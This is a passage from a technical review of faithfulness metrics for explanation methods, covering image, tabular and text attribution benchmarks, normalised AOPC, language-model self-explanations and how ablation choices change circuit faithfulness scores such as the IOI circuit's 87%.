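| AOPC, most relevant first: mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A low AOPC is good when the least relevant pixels are changed first. So if these are correlations of the raw scores, as the paper's description suggests, the negative values in the second row show weak agreement. SHAP's 0.77 in the third row then shows strong conflict, because images that scored well in one test tended to score badly in the other. The network probably loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels change first. The scores of the four real methods under most-relevant-first AOPC also tended to rise and fall together from image to image, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67, so part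 of the score seems to reflect the image rather than the explanation.

### Explanations that should fail

The edge detector is a useful control because we know in advance that it deserves a bad score. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared three such controls (an edge detector, random noise and a fixed blob in the centre of the image) with nine real attribution methods. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

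None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies near the bottom for every network and dataset. One metric, which measures how steadily the model's confidence rises as features are restored in order of importance, ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another. Two versions of deletion gave random noise a good rank with the ResNet-50 networks. A decent rank is much harder to excuse for noise than for the blob, which sits in the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject.

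Researchers can also take a good explanation and damage it by a known amount. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), a team at the bank Capital One, did this with a logistic regression model on synthetic data. The correct attribution is known for such a model, because each feature contributes its value times a learned coefficient. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations, so that more and more cases had an explanation belonging to some other case, and computed three metrics:

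- Ablation perturbs the features in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance falls.
- PGI perturbs only the top-ranked features.
- Bottleneck distance doesn't perturb anything. It compares the overall geometric shape of a set of explanations with the shapes that other methods produce.

Only the ablation score got steadily worse as the damage grew. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations were wrong, and PGI didn't change consistently with the damage.

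Selbæk and Hammer ran a larger version of this test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). Their premise is that a good explanation should let us rebuild the model's predictions. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's contribution at each of its values. Adding up the contributions for a new case gives a prediction, and their metric is how well these predictions match the model's output on unseen data ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match). They applied it to SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots (PDP) show the model's average output as one feature varies, and accumulated local effects (ALE) build a similar curve from small local changes.

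They damaged the curves by adding noise of three strengths. In a final version they shuffled each curve, so that the effect of a high income, for example, might be assigned to a low one. For each metric they counted how often the intact explanation got the better score, over 13 real datasets and four types of model. A metric that scored at random would give the intact explanation the better score half the time.

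| Metric | Weakest noise | Strongest noise | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Match with the model's predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation are closely related, but the shuffled explanation usually scored better than the intact one under infidelity. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this is because shuffling keeps all the sizes of the effects, and infidelity largely tests size. The settings may also have contributed. Their version of infidelity adds small random changes to the features, while faithfulness correlation replaces 30% of them with the average. Yeh and colleagues showed that very small changes favour gradients, and none of these four explanations is a gradient.

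(Selbæk and Hammer admit that damaging the curves may suit their own metric, which is computed from those curves. They don't claim to have beaten faithfulness correlation, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.)

### The same metric with different settings

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the baseline, the colour that replaces removed pixels, rather than from the choice of metric. Stassin and colleagues ran each of their six metrics with four baselines (black, white, random and uniform) and compared the resulting rankings of the twelve methods with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Only selectivity kept tau above 0.85 for every pair of baselines. For pixel flipping, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, so changing the baseline reversed the order of about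 40% of the pairs of methods.

The contrast is odd because selectivity and pixel flipping are both versions of deletion. On ImageNet they removed roughly the same number of pixels at each step, 196 for selectivity and 224 for pixel flipping. But selectivity removed them as a solid 14-by-14 square, while pixel flipping removed the highest-scoring pixels wherever they were. Selectivity's stability didn't make it right, since it is one of the two metrics that gave random noise a good rank.

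On tabular data, the tester has to choose how many features to perturb, and there is no theoretical basis for preferring one number. Barr and colleagues computed PGI for a network that detects spam from 57 features. They explained the network using integrated gradients with several reference inputs, which are separate from the values that the metric uses to perturb features. With up to 11 features perturbed, the explanation that scored best used examples of the opposite class as its reference. From 12 to 41 features, the best one used a sample of the training data, and beyond that, the best one used the median of each feature.

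The type of perturbation also mattered. With Gaussian noise, a random explanation ranked ahead of the one based on medians at the number of features Barr and colleagues had marked for comparison. They take this as a sign that Gaussian noise worked worse here than their alternative, which also changed the ranking.

### First place or only near-ties?

If metrics disagreed only about methods of almost equal quality, the choice of metric wouldn't matter much. The largest test of this on images is the LATEC benchmark, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built from 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It covers photographs and medical images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds (objects described by points in space), with three datasets and three network designs for each type of data. The table shows where six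 of the methods ranked on six of the faithfulness metrics for two-dimensional images, with 1 as the best and 17 as the worst:

| Method | Region perturbation | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness estimate | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Expected gradients | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Raw attention | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
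| Occlusion | 3 | 16 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 14 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| LIME | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Raw attention uses a transformer's attention weights directly, and LRP attention filters them by relevance to the output. Both attention methods work on only one of the three image networks, so there is less evidence for their ranks.

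Three different methods each rank first in at least one of these six columns. Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation (the AOPC of Samek and colleagues) but sixteenth on pixel flipping, even though both tests remove the most important parts first.

The metrics agree much more about which methods rank lowest. LIME or Kernel SHAP comes last in all six columns, and neither ranks higher than eighth on any of the 11 faithfulness metrics. This agreement is limited to images and scans. On point clouds, which have fewer dimensions, LIME comes first on three metrics. Klein and colleagues add that both methods depend heavily on how the tester divides an image into regions.

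For each explanation method, Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks did in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP (another approximation of Shapley values), but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input and two other methods. These shares also include metrics of robustness and complexity, which were compared within their own groups. With so few metrics, a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the ranks were random.

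LATEC has two limits that matter here. It converts all scores to ranks, so its main table can't show whether first and fifth place were far apart or nearly tied. It also has no dummy explanations, so a high rank doesn't show that a method beats noise. (Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice, partly because it ranked well on faithfulness and robustness across the different types of data. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it.)

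The two image benchmarks also disagree about how stable rankings are. Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carry over from one dataset or network to another of the same kind, but Stassin and colleagues found that the rankings from faithfulness metrics varied greatly between datasets and networks. LATEC adjusted its metrics' settings to each dataset and took the median score for each combination of dataset and network. This may have smoothed out some of the variation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

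On tabular data, metrics can agree on the best explanations even when their full rankings differ. Barr and colleagues conclude that their metrics show little consensus, but ablation and PGI give the same top three explanations, in the same order, on one synthetic dataset and all four real ones. The candidates were 12 combinations of explanation method and reference input, plus a random explanation. Bottleneck distance shares at most two of its top three with the other metrics. Barr and colleagues note that it measures similarity and doesn't define what makes an explanation good. If most of the candidates are poor, it will probably rank a poor one highest. Ablation and PGI did differ in the correlations over the full rankings, so they must disagree below the top three.

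Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three methods on 32 datasets, with logistic regression and two types of tree-based model. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the output. The other two methods were Kernel SHAP and LIME. They grouped the results into ten bands according to how accurate the model was (by its F1 score), and the average scores fell in these ranges:

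| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

The faithfulness estimate separates feature ablation from the other methods by a wide margin, while selectivity hardly separates the methods. Within any one band, the best and worst selectivity averages differed by at most about 0.04.

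On cases that all three models classified correctly, feature ablation had the best average on both metrics in nine of the ten bands. The metrics disagree about second place. Kernel SHAP beat LIME on the faithfulness estimate in every band, but LIME beat Kernel SHAP on selectivity in eight. The selectivity gaps are so small that the two methods look nearly tied on that metric.

Feature ablation's large lead on the faithfulness estimate should also be given less weight, because the method and the metric use similar perturbations, as Pereira and colleagues point out. The metric compares the scores with almost the same measurement that produced them. They therefore consider selectivity the fairer way to compare feature ablation with the other two methods, although all three scored about the same on it.

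### Pooled and like-for-like comparisons

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two metrics as a correlation, and the figure depends on what they correlate. Selbæk and Hammer calculated it in two ways. The pooled version ranks every explanation from every dataset, model and data split in one long list. The like-for-like version ranks only the four explanation methods for the same model on the same data, and then averages over 1,040 such comparisons. These are the correlations with their own metric:

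| Metric | Pooled | Like-for-like |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-sensitivity (stability under small input changes) | −0.237 | 0.035 |

Infidelity looks almost unrelated to the new metric in the pooled list, while faithfulness correlation looks closely related to it. That difference almost disappears in the like-for-like comparison.

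A likely reason is that the pooled list mostly reflects differences between datasets. Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, and some of these models predict probabilities while others predict quantities such as wind speed or concrete strength. An explanation of one model can therefore have a far larger infidelity than an explanation of another just because the first model's outputs are larger numbers. Someone choosing between SHAP and LIME for a particular model doesn't need to compare infidelity across models. Pooling can also make agreement look stronger than it is if explanations of some models score better than others on both metrics, which may be what happened with faithfulness correlation.

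The like-for-like agreement is still only moderate. With four methods, two rankings have a correlation of 0.8 if they differ only by a swap of two neighbours, and 0.4 if they differ only by one method moving two places. The averages of 0.43 and 0.45 are therefore close to the correlation when one of the four methods moves two places.

The best method on a single metric can also change with the data. On the 13 real datasets, SHAP's curves reproduced the models better than PDP's did, with an average $R^2$ of 0.80 against 0.70, and SHAP was ahead on 12 of them. ALE scored 0.71, too close to PDP's score to separate the two. But on five synthetic datasets with statistically independent features, PDP beat SHAP every time, by an average of 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer had predicted this from their proof that the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible additive summary of a model when its features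 are independent. The proof doesn't apply when features are correlated, as real ones usually are.

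## Do the metrics agree on models that read text and documents?

The metrics also conflict on text, although words are easier to remove than pixels. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with a nine-word film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The paper uses four attribution methods to explain how a small convolutional network (CNN) judged the review's sentiment. One of them, word omission, scores each word by how much the model's probability falls when only that word is removed.

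They then ranked the explanations by sufficiency and by decision flip. Decision flip is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a tester must remove, most important first, before the predicted label changes. A lower score is better on both metrics.

| Method | Rank on sufficiency | Rank on decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency (gradients) | 3 | 3 |
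| LIME | 4 | 1 |

The best and worst explanations swap ranks between metrics. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is even one such reversal, but a single reversal doesn't show how common reversals are. Chan and colleagues study which metrics can identify a faithful explanation at all, and don't count reversals.

### Telling real explanations from random ones

They define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it scores explanation $u$ above explanation $v$, given that $u$ really is more faithful:

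$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Pairs in which we know which explanation is more faithful are hard to find. Chan and colleagues paired a real explanation with a random one, which gives every token a random score between 0 and 1. The real explanations came from LIME, word omission, and two versions each of saliency and integrated gradients. They collected 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using two models (the CNN and the transformer BERT) and three datasets (single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and news articles sorted by topic).

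The comparison covered six metrics. The first three were comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flip. The fourth was a cruder flip metric that only checks whether removing the top token changes the label. The fifth was the one-at-a-time faithfulness estimate, listed below as correlation. The sixth was a version of monotonicity that adds tokens from least to most important and correlates each token's score with the probability just after it is added. The table gives each metric's average diagnosticity in per cent and the number of model runs needed for an average text.

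| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of tokens | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Decision flip, top token only | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the two highest average diagnosticity scores for both models. But sufficiency leads monotonicity by only 0.3 points, about the size of the sampling error in either average. Monotonicity has the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and comprehensiveness has it in the other three. Much of the reason to prefer sufficiency to monotonicity is that it takes less compute, since monotonicity needs one run of the model per token, or 193 for an average full-length film review.

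Most of the failures behind the 8.1% in the bottom row are probably ties, not cases where the metric scored the random explanation higher. Removing one token rarely changes the label, so the real and random explanations usually both score 0, and the test counts a tie as a failure. With the other flip metric, if the model gives an empty text the same label as the full one, removing words may never change the label, however good the explanation is.

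### What beating noise can establish

A metric that can't distinguish a real explanation from noise is unlikely to make finer distinctions well, so the test gives a reason to reject some metrics. It can't rank good explanations, because it never compares two of them. Suppose one metric always ranks LIME above integrated gradients, another always ranks them the other way round, and both always put noise last. Both have a diagnosticity of 100%, yet they disagree about every text. Sufficiency has better diagnosticity than decision flip, which is some reason to trust it more on the review of the cop story, but the test doesn't directly show whether word omission explained that review better than LIME did.

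Even against noise, comprehensiveness fails on about a quarter of the pairs. These failures may not matter much for an average over thousands of texts, but they matter more for checking individual explanations, one of the two main uses of these metrics according to Chan and colleagues.

The test also assumes that the real explanations are better than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ should be small because real methods use the model and random scores don't. But using the model doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and Samek and colleagues had already found gradient maps that did worse than a random ordering on one image dataset. If the random explanation were better in 10% of the pairs, the possible error would be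 at least as large as the gap between the first and fifth metrics on BERT.

Some of the pairs are also too easy for the correlation metric. It uses the same measurement as word omission, so it should automatically succeed on the one sixth of the pairs that came from word omission. Its success rate on the remaining BERT pairs would then be only about 60%.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used diagnosticity to test softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in which how much of a token is erased depends on its attribution score. The softer versions raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The starting values are far below the 0.74 to 0.77 that Chan and colleagues reported for BERT. The later study used normalised metrics and partly different datasets, so the figures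 aren't directly comparable, but diagnosticity evidently depends a lot on the set-up. The metrics in the later study still ranked the attribution methods differently.

### Why scores from different models don't compare

Researchers also use these metrics to compare how easy models are to explain, for instance after a new kind of training. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the result can depend on the models alone, regardless of how good the explanations are. They compute both metrics as an AOPC over the whole text, removing the most important words first for comprehensiveness and the least important first for sufficiency.

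For example, one model might add up four features, all present, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and another might do the same with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are the correct attributions, so explanations that report them are perfect. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, and sufficiency is 0.50 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The second model scores better on both metrics because it relies mostly on one feature.

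Interactions between features have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues compare these two models, again with four features:

- The OR model gives 0.7 if at least one of features 1 and 2 is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of features 3 and 4 is.
- The AND model gives the same amounts, but only if both features in a pair are present.

Trying every possible order of removal shows that AOPC can only lie between 0.325 and 0.6 for the OR model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the AND model. Higher is better for comprehensiveness, so even the worst possible explanation of the AND model beats the best possible explanation of the OR model. The reverse is true for sufficiency, where lower is better. The two metrics therefore rank the two models' explanations in opposite orders of faithfulness, whichever explanations are used.

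Their remedy is to place each score within its attainable range:

1. Compute the AOPC for the order that the explanation gives.
2. Search the other orders of the same words, in the same model, for the lowest and highest AOPC.
3. Subtract the lowest value and divide by the distance between the two.

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

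The best result is now 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. The table shows the effect on the comprehensiveness of two methods in two models, for a single text. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

| Model and method | AOPC | Attainable range | Normalised AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, LIME | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Model P, attention | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Model Q, LIME | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.45 |
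| Model Q, attention | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.30 |

Both explanations of Q score higher than both explanations of P before normalisation, but lower afterwards. LIME scores higher than attention in each model both before and after, because on a single text normalisation applies the same subtraction and division to every method. Normalisation can change the order of methods only in an average over many texts, where texts with a narrow range count for more.

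Edin and colleagues tested this with twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On very short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They then measured how far the rankings before and after normalisation agreed, using Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
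|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changes the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the methods. The 0.25 on AG News means that more than a third of the model pairs swapped order.

Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. This criticism applies less to the reversal that Hase and colleagues found between LIME and Anchors, because it compares two methods within each model. Their random search for the best sufficiency in effect estimated one of the limits, and the estimate differed between the standard and the counterfactual-trained models.

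Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Twelve words have 479 million possible orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues build up orders one word at a time and keep only the most promising ones at each step. With five candidates per step, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on BERT. On AG News, it took 1,000 candidates before the limits stopped changing, possibly because some words there have an effect only when removed together.

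The highest attainable AOPC is the best score that a search can find, and the order that produces it may not be a faithful explanation. The search can exploit off-distribution inputs, so a normalised score of 0.75 doesn't mean that an explanation is 75% faithful. Normalisation also can't change how either metric ranks explanations of the same output, so any conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on that output remains.

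### Documents with text, layout and images

The broadest recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), covers models that read scanned forms, receipts and reports. It applies 13 attribution methods to four models on eight datasets. Two of the models use only text, one also uses the position of words on the page, and one uses text, word positions and the page image. The tasks are to classify a document, label each word in it (as part of an address, for example) or answer a question about it. Nine of its 17 metrics measure faithfulness.

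Testing explanations of document models requires a baseline for each kind of input. Saifullah and colleagues replaced random parts of the documents with various candidates and kept the ones that reduced the model's performance least. For the model that uses images, these included the mask token for words and the average image for the picture. They used the same baselines to compute the attributions and to score them, which may have helped occlusion, one of the methods that scored best on faithfulness.

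They then calculated rank correlations between the metrics across all datasets, models and methods:

| Metrics | Correlation with other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| AOPC, ABPC, sufficiency, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation | strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N | moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak, and only with the faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | none |

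Some of the strong agreement follows from how ABPC is defined. ABPC is the area between the perturbation curves, the same subtraction as Blücher and colleagues' SRG, so it includes the AOPC curve. Its other curve comes from removing the least important features first, which is equivalent to insertion when the baseline is shared, and sufficiency in this study works much like insertion. ABPC therefore combines the information in AOPC and sufficiency. The agreement between AOPC and sufficiency is more informative, because their formulas don't guarantee it. On these models, removing the top features and restoring them gave broadly similar rankings of the methods.

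Infidelity and monotonicity failed to distinguish the methods more than they contradicted the other metrics. Monotonicity here is 1 only if the model's output rises at every step, and even a small dip makes it 0. Most explanations scored 0. Chan and colleagues' monotonicity is a correlation, which tolerates small dips, so its good diagnosticity doesn't carry over to this stricter metric of the same name.

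Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity unreliable in this setting. The cause may be the perturbation, which added random noise to the inputs. Sensitivity-N, a special case of the infidelity formula that replaces groups of features with their baselines, agreed moderately well with the other metrics.

Explanation methods that scored well on the metrics still disagreed about which features mattered. Saifullah and colleagues found occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients to be the strongest methods over all their criteria, and all three ranked in the top four on faithfulness. But for the model that uses images, tested on a dataset of scanned documents, the share of the top 10% of features that belonged to the image was 18% with integrated gradients, 59% with occlusion and 83% with raw attention.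 The choice of method therefore changes whether the model appears to rely mainly on the text or on the image.

### Large language models

BERT and the document models are small by current standards, and few studies have yet compared these metrics directly on large language models. More often, researchers use comprehensiveness and sufficiency without questioning them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects faithfulness. This involves comparing different models, and Edin and colleagues recommend normalising for such comparisons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the two names but redefines both metrics in terms of the predicted label, as Sun and colleagues did with sufficiency.

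*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) comes closer to a comparison on current models. It had language models name the three features behind an answer in order of importance, then compared that order with each feature's measured necessity and sufficiency (roughly the ideas behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency). The average correlations ranged from 0.014 to 0.755. When the task was to recommend an advisor, the model that seemed best at ranking its own reasons depended on the criterion. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest correlation for necessity, at 0.571, but only 0.273 for sufficiency, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on a low setting, had the highest for sufficiency, at 0.515. On another task, monitoring prompts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest correlation for both.

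Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extended diagnosticity to explanations that language models write in sentences. They compare two sensible explanations, because random text would be too easy to reject. They edit a model to create two versions with different false facts, for example that the singer Rihanna is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for one version and an unfaithful one for the other. This avoids the main weakness of the random comparison, provided that the edited model actually uses the new fact to reach its answer.

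The study tested seven metrics on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. In its first results, released in February 2025, all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics with continuous scores did better than those that give only a yes or no, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' test, where the top-token flip metric performed poorly. The seven metrics were designed for written explanations and don't include comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so the study doesn't show how well those two would detect an unfaithful explanation that isn't just noise.

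## What choices go into a circuit's faithfulness score, and how far does each move it?

Researchers test a circuit by removing parts of the network instead of parts of the input, which involves even more choices. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the best-known score, 87%, for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the circuit with small changes to the method. Some changes raised the score above 100%, and others lowered it.

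### How the IOI circuit got its 87%

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each word position separately. The proposed circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others turn attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and eight backup heads, which take over if the name movers fail.

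Wang and colleagues tested it in five steps:

1. They generated IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the full model's logit difference. It averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name.
2. They generated more sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These ABC prompts keep the grammar but have no single right answer.
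3. For each head outside the circuit, they averaged its activations over the ABC prompts, separately for each template and word position.
4. They ran the model on the IOI sentences again, with these averages in place of the outside heads' activations.
5. They compared the new average logit difference with the old one. The two differed by 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87%.

The researchers did not average over the IOI sentences themselves because that would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, the main clue to the answer. They also did not average across templates, because the same position plays a different grammatical role in each template and the averages would have mixed verbs with nouns.

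They also left every MLP running, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore applies to the 26 heads plus all the MLPs.

### Six choices

Miller and colleagues break a circuit faithfulness test down into six choices: granularity, type of component, replacement value, token positions, direction, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

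A circuit's units can be whole layers, heads or single neurons, and this choice of granularity affects how compact the circuit looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons inside the MLPs than when they were the individual numbers in the MLPs' outputs. Grouping units can also inflate their apparent effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, gave a larger GPT-2 model a corrupted prompt and restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. The peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same MLPs one at a time.

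The tester must also decide whether to intervene on nodes, edges or paths. Every component, or node, in these models adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so it has a connection, or edge, to each of them. Replacing a node's output therefore changes what all later components receive, while replacing the value sent along one edge changes it only for the component at the other end. A path is a chain of edges from input to output. Miller and colleagues left path tests out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

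For the replacement value, there are five main options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average being there.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and uses the activations that result.
- Mean ablation uses an average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, such as an ABC prompt.
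- Optimal ablation uses constants that the tester learns from data so as to harm the model as little as possible.

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the dataset. If a head outputs a name on every ABC prompt, its average output still indicates that a name should come next, but not which name. A reader of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post by Miller and colleagues about their paper, pointed out that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the tester names the dataset. An average over ordinary web text would remove much more than an average over ABC prompts.

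Token positions affect the score because a circuit can include a component at only some positions in the sentence. The IOI circuit, for example, includes its duplicate-detecting heads only at the second "John". A tester can follow these restrictions or treat every position alike.

The last two choices, direction and set, together determine what a good result looks like. The tester can start from a normal prompt and damage the model's activations, or start from a corrupted prompt (a similar one with a different answer) and restore normal activations. Either can be done to the circuit or to everything outside it:

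| Starting prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is good |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | ablate the circuit | performance collapses |
| Normal | ablate everything else | performance survives |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | performance returns |
| Corrupted | restore everything else | performance stays poor |

Wang and colleagues ablated every component outside the circuit on a normal prompt. Restoring the circuit on a corrupted prompt is more lenient in one respect, because the restored information can leave the circuit and reach the output through other components. Ablating those components blocks these routes.

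*How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that restoring and damaging activations are not symmetric, because restoring them shows whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, while damaging them shows whether they are necessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A test of necessity would therefore make the name movers look almost irrelevant, just as removing "superb" from the film review had no effect while "brilliant" remained.

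Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies, published from 2020 to 2023. Every study resampled except the one on IOI, which used means:

| Subject | Units | Component type | Positions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads, neurons | nodes | all | restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | layers | nodes | specified | restore the circuit |
| IOI | heads | nodes | specified | ablate everything else |
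| Automated circuit discovery | heads, MLPs | edges | all | ablate everything else |
| Python docstrings | heads | nodes | all | restore the circuit |
| Choosing a later year | heads, MLPs | paths | all | ablate everything else |
| Athletes' sports | heads, MLPs | paths | specified | ablate everything else |

No two of the seven used the same method, so if one of these circuits scores 90% and another 80%, we can't conclude that the first is more faithful. An appendix to the same paper describes the docstring test differently, as ablating everything outside the circuit, but no two methods would match even then.

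### What the changes do to the score

Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the IOI circuit:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | lower |
| Treat all positions alike instead of following the circuit's specification | lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | higher |
| Use prompts that begin "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John", when the answer is "Mary" | higher |

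The difference between resampling and mean ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The first three comparisons used means over 100 ABC prompts, unlike the original set-up, so they differ from the 87% measurement in more than one setting.

The most surprising result is that ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Ablating nodes leaves all the connections between the surviving heads intact, including those that the circuit doesn't list. Ablating edges cuts the unlisted connections too, so we might expect a lower score. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so an edge test at those positions matches their hypothesis best. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Either something outside the proposed circuit normally reduces the model's preference for the right name, or the replacement values increase it.

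A stricter test can also lower the score. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, ran a path-based test that preserved only the direct interactions between heads in the circuit. The logit difference dropped to 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a spread of plus or minus 64 percentage points. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths matter too.

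The faithfulness score also depends on the size of the dataset used for averaging. In their blog post, Miller and colleagues say that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%, and that larger datasets gave higher scores. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over more prompts removes this information. If they are right, this may also partly explain why resampling gives lower scores, since each replacement comes from a single prompt.

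Two other circuits showed similar sensitivity. One completes a Python function's docstring (its description) in a small four-layer model. Under edge ablation, it scored much better with means than with resampling. But restricting the circuit to its specified positions gave low scores, the opposite of the IOI result. The low scores suggest that the circuit's heads also matter at positions the original researchers left out.

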